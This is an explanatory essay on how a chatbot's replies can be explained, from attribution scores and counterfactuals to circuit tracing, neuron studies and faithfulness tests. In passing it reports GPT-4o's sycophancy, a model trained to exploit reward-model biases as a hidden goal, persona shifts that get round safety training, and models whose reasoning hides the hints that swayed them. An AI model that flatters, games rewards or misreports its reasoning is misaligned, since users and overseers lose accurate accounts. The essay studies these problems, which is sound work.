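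The main objection to leave-one-out used to be the amount of computation, because an input with a thousand parts needs a thousand and one runs of the model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that it can be made more than 300 times faster by reusing calculations, testing whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that if a model responds stably enough to removals, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the prompt's length.

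Redundancy is a harder problem. Suppose the shop had also written the thirty-day limit into the system prompt. Removing the returns page might then lower the probability only from 0.02 to 0.018, a score of 0.11, because the limit is still in the prompt. Removing only the line from the prompt would have as little effect. Each looks unimportant on its own, but removing both would make the refusal very unlikely.

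Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, tested four models on long documents with charts and tables. They used questions that the models had answered correctly and whose answers appeared in more than one place. In 41 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the model still answered correctly when they hid the officially marked place but failed when they hid every copy they had found. The percentages are rough because there were only 25 to 32 questions per model. Hiding all the copies shows that the answer depends on the fact, but it doesn't show which copy the model read.

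What a model learned in training acts like another copy, and nobody can remove it from the input. A low score may therefore mean that a page was irrelevant or that the model had already learned its contents. Trinh and colleagues tested four attribution methods and could not tell the two cases apart from the scores. Abbas and colleagues got a similar result when they used leave-one-out to tell whether a claim came from the passages or from training. The method scored between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

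One response is to train a program to mark the evidence. *Jevidence* (2026) presents a program that learned from leave-one-out scores but agrees better than they do with the evidence that people mark, even for questions the model can answer without the document. In those cases, the program usefully shows readers where the document supports the answer, but the model didn't need that passage to produce it. The low leave-one-out score may therefore be the more faithful explanation.

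Some high scores are equally unhelpful. If the engineer deletes the customer's request for her money back, Emma's reply no longer makes sense and its probability falls sharply. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) warns that removal methods can give the question overwhelming credit for this reason, even when the informative evidence is elsewhere. Scores for single parts also don't show how the parts work together. Emma's refusal depends on comparing "five weeks" with "thirty days", and Sun describes methods that score pairs of words to show such connections. But no removal method can score the guarantee page, because it was never in the input.

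### The smallest change that would have altered the reply

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. Ideally, the explanation describes the smallest change that would have changed the result. It is meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and it does not require anyone to reveal or understand how the system works internally.

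At least two counterfactuals are true of Emma's refusal. If the customer had bought the kettle five days later, Emma would have agreed to the refund. This is useless to the customer, who cannot change the date. If the customer had written that the kettle "is faulty" instead of "has stopped working", the search program would have found the guarantee page and Emma would have offered her the money. The customer learns from this what to type next, and she also has good grounds for complaint, because the two phrases mean the same thing. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals because the smallest change is not always the most helpful.

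The difference between two messages is harder to measure than the difference between £30,000 and £45,000. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats an edit as smaller when it preserves more of the original text, and does not claim that the edits it studies are the smallest possible. This measure is practical, but inserting the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse what a customer is asking for.

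A chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, so a single changed reply proves little. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compare rates. In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B, explaining some code, said that a function called with the numbers 10 and 2 would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The misleading names had evidently caused most of the errors.

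An investigation like this cost about one or two dollars, which is cheap for a developer studying a recurring fault but expensive for a shop that wants to explain every reply. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured rates and assume that many of the written explanations based on them are partly wrong. The shop should be equally careful. An experiment can confirm that the word "faulty" changes Emma's answer, but someone has to check the search program's log to learn that the missing page was the reason.

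A correct counterfactual can also mislead the person who acts on it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a woman with $4,000 in her account and advises her to increase it to $14,000. She will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that it won't matter if she is two years older when she has saved the money. With a complicated model, neither is certain. The researchers want the bank to add a card listing the conditions under which its advice holds. In one of their examples, the advice to save 100 Deutschmarks holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account.

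These cards were developed for tables of facts such as age and income. Free text would be much harder, because nobody can check everything else a customer might write. Emma's customer could use the word "faulty" but also mention that she has thrown away the box, and still be refused.

### Training history

Suppose the shop finds that Emma refuses doubtful requests more often than its human staff do, regardless of the system prompt. The cause may be the model's training. Perhaps the developer rewarded short, definite answers. Explaining a model's tendencies by its training mainly helps developers, who can change the training, and outsiders who want to judge how carefully the developers trained the model.

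OpenAI had to give such an explanation in 2025. On 24 and 25 April, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the damage and began restoring the earlier version the next day. In a short statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

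According to this account, OpenAI already trained the model with several reward signals, and the April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The account also explains that OpenAI released the update because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead.

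The software developer Simon Willison had found the first statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service has failed. The comparison fits because the second statement explains a change in the model's general behaviour by describing its training history and the company's own decisions. A user whose business plan ChatGPT had called brilliant could not learn from it whether the praise was due to the update, the way he had asked or the plan.

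There is good evidence that OpenAI's explanation is faithful in blaming the update, since the company reports that the earlier version gave more balanced responses. The evidence about which part of the update was responsible is weaker. OpenAI calls its account an "early assessment" and reports no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The episode also shows the limits of instructions as explanations. The model flattered users even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. A new system prompt then reduced the flattery, although the old one had not caused it, so fixing a fault with an instruction does not show that instructions caused it.

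A year later, OpenAI had better evidence to explain a stranger habit, its models' use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a "Nerdy" personality that users could select accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore nearly eighty times as frequent per response with the Nerdy personality as in the rest of ChatGPT.

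The Nerdy system prompt explained part of this, but the habit also appeared without it. OpenAI compared pairs of training outputs for the same task, one with a creature and one without. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the version with the creature higher. During training, creature words increased almost in proportion in outputs with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that the habit had spread from the first group to the second. The most convincing check would be to train a new model without this reward. GPT-5.5 could not serve as this check because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

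### What people want to know

The customer wants a short answer that is relevant to her kettle, not all of this. In 2019, the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed research on how people explain things to each other and considered how it could inform AI. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, summarise the findings they used to design their own system.

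People's "why" questions are usually contrastive: they want to know why one thing happened rather than another they had in mind. Emma's customer may want to know why she was refused a refund rather than given one, or why she was refused when her neighbour was not. The return period explains the refusal. But if the neighbour's toaster was also five weeks old and he described it as "faulty", only the search program's mistake explains why they were treated differently.

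Good explanations are also selective. A complete list of the causes of Emma's reply would include the delivery page, the customer's spelling and billions of weights, but people want only the few causes that account for the difference they are asking about. Finally, explaining is social, because one person tries to give another what they need to understand. Miller's survey applies the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which information should be true, sufficient but not excessive, relevant and clear. The table of leave-one-out scores may be true, but as an answer to the customer it would violate all the other maxims.

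Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows how much shorter an explanation can be when the question asks why an agent did one thing rather than another. BDI agents are programs that choose their actions from explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In his example, an agent wants coffee and can get it from the kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that the colleague with the coffee machine was out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, two parts are enough: it had its own card, and it prefers to use it.

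When Winikoff tested such answers on people, he found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones and trusted the system more after reading them. But he found no clear benefit in giving an explanation rather than none, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. So the shop has good reason not to answer a simple "why?" with a full explanation.

### Explanation as a conversation

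Since a chatbot can take further questions, it doesn't have to guess which contrast the customer has in mind. In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) propose that researchers study an explanation as an exchange over several turns instead of as a finished text. In one of their scenarios, a health app flags something that a 72-year-old woman should discuss with her doctor. She asks what she said to prompt this, and it responds with her average blood pressure, a count of tired days and a score for taking her medicine. The information is accurate, but she finds it confusing and never mentions it to the doctor. The app could have started with one point and asked whether she wanted to hear more.

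The proposal suits the refund case well. The customer might ask, "Even though it's broken?", adding the contrast missing from her first question. Emma could then say that the thirty days apply to unwanted goods and that different rules may apply to broken ones. However, Mathur and Desai offer scenarios based on earlier research and report no experiment of their own showing that people understand more this way.

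They also describe the main danger, which is that a chatbot may invent its reasons afterwards. In another scenario, a man asks a travel assistant why it recommended a place. It answers that he had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors, so it chose family-friendly parks. He is pleased, but he cannot tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant chose them afterwards because they sounded convincing. Follow-up questions don't solve this, because the same model writes the answers. A long, friendly conversation may make an invented reason more convincing.

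A follow-up question is also new input. "Even though it's broken?" might lead the search program to the guarantee page, and Emma might then apologise and grant the refund. The customer would have her money, but she still would not know why Emma had first refused it. To explain the refusal, Emma would need information about its first reply from outside the conversation, such as a log of the pages the search program had found.

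### A program that kept a record

A computer program could answer such questions about itself more than fifty years ago. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) described SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks around a table and discussed them in English. In a well-known conversation, a user asks it to stack two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, which requires taking a green pyramid off one of the red blocks. The user later asks when it picked up the pyramid, then repeatedly asks why. The annotated transcript in *SHRDLU the Robot* shows that SHRDLU's answers follow a chain of goals.

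1. Build the stack that the user asked for.
2. For that, put the red cube on a large green cube.
3. For that, clear the top of the red cube.
4. For that, get rid of the green pyramid.
5. For that, pick up the pyramid.

Each time SHRDLU was asked "why?", it answered with the goal one level up. It picked up the pyramid "to get rid of it", and it did that "to clear off the red cube". *Winograd's SHRDLU* explains that the program found these answers by going through a tree of subgoals. The answers are faithful because SHRDLU reported the goals it had acted on, and they are short and relevant because each gives only one goal. Winikoff's coffee-fetching agent works on the same principle but also records its preferences and the conditions it found, so it can say why it did one thing rather than another.

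A language model keeps no such record. It can generate a reply token by token without recording a goal or a reason for choosing one word over another. The software often stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to save work, a technique Liu and colleagues use in their shortcuts, but these are unlabelled numbers that anyone with the model could recalculate from the same text. Something like a goal may exist in the network's activity, but researchers would have to find it.

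When the customer asks Emma to explain the refusal, the model generates its answer the same way it generated the refusal, whereas SHRDLU looked its answer up. Finding out whether an answer generated this way can still be faithful requires experiments.

An ordinary program outside the model could decide on refunds from the purchase date and the product's condition, record the rule it applied, and leave only the wording to Emma. The shop could then answer a customer's "why?" much as SHRDLU did. But customers don't fill in forms when they chat, so the model would still have to turn "it has stopped working" into "faulty: yes" or "faulty: no" before the program could apply its rule. The record would show which the model chose, but not why.

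## What can researchers read inside the model?

A language model doesn't record its reasons for a reply, but anyone who runs one can record every number it computes while producing the reply. Anthropic's researchers have used a method called circuit tracing to explain from these numbers, at least in part, why a model produced a particular word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

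### From recorded activity to a cause

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a large set of neurons then transforms the information at each token. A neuron's activity at each token is a single number. Researchers can easily record these numbers, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active ones explains very little.

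Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to describe the same activity in terms of features. A feature stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. The second network uses the active features to rebuild the output of the neurons in each layer, and its training minimises

loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(*c* · ‖*W*ₗᵢ‖ · *a*ₗᵢ)

The first term sums, over all layers, the squared distance between yₗ, the real output of the neurons in layer *l*, and ŷₗ, the output rebuilt from features. It is small when the features reproduce the real output well.

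The second term keeps the number of active features small. The activity of feature *i* in layer *l* is *a*ₗᵢ, and ‖*W*ₗᵢ‖ is the strength with which the feature writes to the rebuilt output. Tanh is 0 at 0, then rises and levels off at 1, so an inactive feature adds no penalty and a clearly active one adds about 1, however active it is. The constant *c* determines how quickly the penalty levels off, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. If one more active feature would reduce the squared error by 0.25, using it lowers the total loss at λ = 0.1, where the weighted penalty is about 0.1, but raises it at λ = 0.3, where the penalty is about 0.3. Without this term, training could spread every concept over thousands of features, which would be no easier to read than the neurons.

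The largest such network for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers name a feature by reading passages in which it is active. One feature might respond to Texas, and another might push the model towards saying "Austin".

The next step is to trace which features drive which. For a single prompt, the researchers hold the attention fixed and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the real activity. The influence of a source feature *s* on a target feature *t* is then a simple product,

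influence(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activity of the source and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" feature has activity 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has strength 0.5, it contributes 2. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can work backwards from a word in the reply to the words of the prompt. The result is a graph that may have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the less influential parts, typically cutting the number of features tenfold at a cost of 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

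At this stage the researchers have only a hypothesis. They built the corrected network to give the same output as the original, but it may calculate that output differently. To test whether the features cause the reply, they change those features in the original model and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey and colleagues demonstrate this with the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, the model appeared to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, alongside a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have changed it. The researchers had fixed their labels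 and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Such tests are still fairly coarse, because they usually change whole groups of features at once, often far beyond their normal activity. Ameisen and colleagues also compared predicted and measured influence for many pairs of features and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predictions were much worse for effects many layers later.

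### Why a chatbot declines to answer, or invents something

When a user asks Haiku to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays, the reply is an apology that it cannot find a record of him. The name is unfamiliar to the model. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, the reply is "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues traced both replies and found that the model declines by default.

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
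2. A name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. If the name is well known, features specific to that person activate "known answer" features, which suppress both of the other groups.
4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, the features that push towards naming a sport determine the reply.

Batkin's name doesn't trigger step 3, so the model gives its default apology. The same circuit can misfire when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. For Karpathy, some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. His name was apparently enough to switch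 off the default apology, and the model then produced a plausible title.

The researchers tested this account by changing the "known answer" features.

| Question | Unchanged model | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Features turned up: names a seemingly random sport |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Features turned down: sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
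| A paper by Batson | Declines | Features turned up: invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names someone else's paper | Features turned down: eventually declines |

This finding explains a conversational reply in a way that the user could not have learned from the reply itself. It answers the contrastive question of why the model invented a title instead of declining to answer. It also gives engineers something to fix, because the circuit treats a familiar name as a sign that the model can answer. But the explanation is incomplete. Its simple version predicts that activating the "unfamiliar name" features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, and activating them was not enough. Lindsey and colleagues also leave open whether the circuit involves any deeper representation of what information the model has.

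### What the tracing leaves out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Part of the loss arises because the features rebuild Haiku's activity imperfectly, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. In a smaller test model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with features without any correction, and the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the cases. The cases were moderately difficult because the researchers had excluded tokens that the original model predicted with high confidence.

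A more serious gap is that the graphs show what information attention carried from one token to another, but not why. In one example, a user asks in what year the Second World War ended and offers three answers, of which (B) is 1945. The graph traces the model's reply "B" to the letter B in the question, but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. A trace of Emma's refusal might likewise connect "thirty" in the reply with "thirty" on the returns page, confirming that the number came from the page without showing why the model applied that rule to a broken kettle.

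The graphs also show only active features, but an invented answer depends on the "can't answer" features being inactive. The researchers found the circuit by comparing a prompt about a known person with one about an unknown person. So they needed a contrast in mind before they could look for the cause, much as people do when they ask each other "why?"

Finally, each graph explains only one token. This is often enough for a refusal, because Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the decision shows at the first word. A graph is less helpful for a long reply whose point develops over several sentences. A trained researcher typically needs one or two hours to understand a graph, and longer to test it, so a shop could not use this method to explain its chatbot's replies to customers.

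### The character that speaks

Post-training attaches habits such as declining to answer by default to the assistant role, not to the network itself. When Lindsey and colleagues removed the chat format and had Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it added "Pickleball".

The same researchers studied a model deliberately trained to have a strange habit of this kind. It had learned to give answers that the automatic scorers used in training would rate highly, including answers that fit their supposed biases, one of which was toward chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the scorers' biases were active in every conversation in the chat format, even when the biases were irrelevant to the question. Suppressing these features changed the answer to "vegetables". But the graph also showed stronger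 routes to "Chocolate" that started from ordinary cooking features and bypassed the bias features, so the hidden goal only partly explains the answer.

Other work looks for a character trait as a whole instead of tracing a reply. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors*, had a language model write opposing system prompts, for example one encouraging flattery and one discouraging it. They recorded the network's activity during the replies and computed

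trait direction = average activity in replies with the trait − average activity in replies without it

The result is a direction, a pattern of activity across a whole layer that can be present to varying degrees. The researchers found directions for evil, flattery and making up facts in two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Adding a direction to the model's activity during a conversation strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait, so these directions also have a causal effect.

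The researchers could read the direction just before the model began its reply, and the reading correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the trait then appeared. Much of this correlation came from the difference between prompts that openly encouraged a trait and prompts that discouraged it, so the method may miss subtler shifts. It also finds only traits that somebody has thought of and can bring out with a prompt. A high reading for flattery could warn an operator that a reply is likely to flatter, but it would not explain why the model praised a particular business plan.

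In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 characters in three larger open models. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant, with consultants and analysts at the assistant end and ghosts and hermits at the other. When the researchers pushed the models' activity away from the assistant end, the models adopted other identities more readily, and some invented human life stories for themselves. Emotional conversations could cause the same shift without any intervention. Limiting this drift roughly halved the harmful replies to prompts that use a persona to get round safety training.

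These findings suggest how a persona prompt could double GPT-4.5's score in Jones and Bergen's imitation test without changing its weights. The prompt may move the network's activity into a region where the model speaks as someone other than the assistant. However, neither study ran an imitation test. Reading such a direction also requires access to the network's activity, which an interrogator, or a shop that rents its model from another company, normally doesn't have.

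### Are single neurons readable after all?

Circuit tracing relies on a second network because researchers believed that the model's neurons were unreadable. The leading theory, called superposition, was that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and therefore packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence, including some that Cammarata had helped produce.

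The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In language models, Cammarata describes neurons that start by detecting one thing and expand to related things during training. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw this neuron only after training might well think the things it detects are unrelated.

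In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7 per cent, but it used a different model and different methods. The 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as "one job" and how much weak activity is ignored. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

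Goodfire followed it in November with a more technical study of a single mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In such a model, only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts, process each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in the working experts, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and describe each one in words. Given a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These tests check whether a description predicts new cases, so they are better evidence than a researcher's impression that a neuron has a clear meaning.

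Anthropic published similar findings two weeks later. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. They used a tool related to the one in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which reads out the concepts a model is ready to put into words. One neuron in an open Llama model is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An earlier automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name. In Shone and Dunlap's sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

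Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An operator who only wants to detect harmful text may therefore do better with a trained classifier, even if the neurons are easier to read.

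### Is there a short explanation to find?

Readable neurons do not by themselves answer the main objection to mechanistic interpretability, as this research is usually called. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the research wrongly assumes systems this complex have a mechanistic explanation short enough for people to grasp, and that years of effort have produced little insight into how AI behaves. They could point to Google DeepMind, which had just reduced its work on a technique closely related to Anthropic's trained features.

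Lindsey and colleagues partly agree. They say their most consistent finding is that the mechanisms behind even simple replies are complex, and that describing them faithfully seems to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph".

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to Goodfire by a little-known group writing as inneratom-ai, measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token if the prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest to about 286,000 in the largest, which has 36 times as many neurons. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, which seems to favour Goodfire, but describing what all 286,000 do for one token would still take nearly three million words, at ten words per neuron. The group also found that Goodfire's model keeps about 18 per cent of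 its active neurons, rather than 8, once the count includes an expert that is always switched on. It has not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the leading models.

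The neuron findings and the objection are compatible, because explaining each part of a model doesn't shorten the description of the whole. Whether that length matters depends on the question. A few groups of features are enough to explain why Haiku invented a paper by Karpathy, and the experiments confirm that those features affected its reply. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection therefore seems too strong as a claim about individual replies, though it fits the three-quarters of prompts for which tracing gave no satisfying answer. It is much stronger against attempts to show that a model contains nothing dangerous, because the danger could be in the part that nobody has read. Lindsey and colleagues say that if they found no problem using their method, this would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

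The two best-known research teams have since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026), saying that it now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and on detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. The need for such detection is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

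## Can a chatbot truthfully explain itself?

A customer can ask Emma why the refund was refused and get an understandable answer in seconds, whereas a trained researcher may need hours to trace how the model produced a single word of the refusal. But language models learned to write explanations from human text, so they tend to give the explanation a human would give. If the model reached its answer in another way, its explanation can sound reasonable and still be false.

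### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic found a simple example in 2025, when its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9), which is the method children learn at school.

The researchers also traced the features that had led to the answer. They found two calculations running in parallel.

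1. One group of features worked with rough sizes and arrived at a sum of about 92.
2. Another group used only the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The network combined the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The trace showed these steps rather than a carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to add "in its head" without a method to copy, and developed its own.

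The school method justifies the answer well, since anyone who follows it will get 95. But it is a false account of what the model did, and it could mislead a user about what else the model can do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, but a rough estimate and a last digit are not enough to work out the middle digits of a twenty-digit sum.

The same research includes a case in which the model's written reasoning was faithful. In a problem involving the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it took the square root of 64, and the features showed it doing so. The cosine of 23,423 was too hard for it. In one attempt it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation, although their method could have missed one. In another, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply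 the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's number, the supposed cosine changed to match.

### Planting a hint

Few researchers can look inside a commercial model, so most tests of faithfulness use only its inputs and outputs. In one common method, researchers add a hint like the user's 4, check whether it changes the answer, and then check whether the model's explanation gives the hint as a reason.

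Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with A. The researcher asks again, adding that a professor favours C, and the model now answers C. Nothing else has changed, so the remark presumably made the difference. If the model's reasoning argues for C without mentioning the professor, it has left out a cause of the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) sets out the score formally. In words, it is

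score = (switches to the hinted answer that the explanation credits to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

The paper uses this score with models set to always give the same response to the same input. With a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, some of the switches would have happened anyway.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two models that write out their reasoning, and later work built on their results. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. At Claude's rate, if hints changed 200 answers, the reasoning would mention the hint about 50 times and give only other reasons about 150 times. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so a detailed explanation is not a sign of honesty. When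 further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open models, asking each 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures of 2025 do not hold for every model. Small differences between models mean little, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and the models acknowledged only 53.9 per cent of the hints that played on their tendency to agree with people. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful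 hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

People who see only the final answer learn much less than people who can read the reasoning. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. Young infers that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, but the answers may simply be short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a shop's customer normally sees only the answer, so they would usually not find out that a hint had influenced it.

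Failing the hint test is good evidence that an explanation omitted something important. Passing is weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a model can admit the professor's influence and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. The score also ignores hints that made no difference, so a model that credited every hint it saw would get full marks. And the test provides little data if hints rarely influence a model's answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, expect this problem to grow as models improve. They quote Anthropic's admission in 2025 that it did not "currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness" for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

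### Asking for an edit that changes the answer

Emma could also give a counterfactual explanation, for example that it would have granted the refund if the customer had written that the kettle "is faulty". Anyone can check this prediction about the model by sending that message.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* applies this check in three steps to film reviews and to pairs of sentences whose relationship the model has to judge.

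1. The model gives a verdict on a text, for example that a review is favourable.
2. The researchers ask the model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own verdict would change.
3. They give the edited text to the same model and ask for a new verdict.

The flip rate is the proportion of edits that succeed,

flip rate = (1/*N*) × Σᵢ **1**[*f*(*x*′ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

where *N* is the number of texts, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the verdict on the original text and *f*(*x*′ᵢ) is the verdict on the edited one. The term in bold is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. A model that changes its own verdict with 80 of 100 edits has a flip rate of 0.8.

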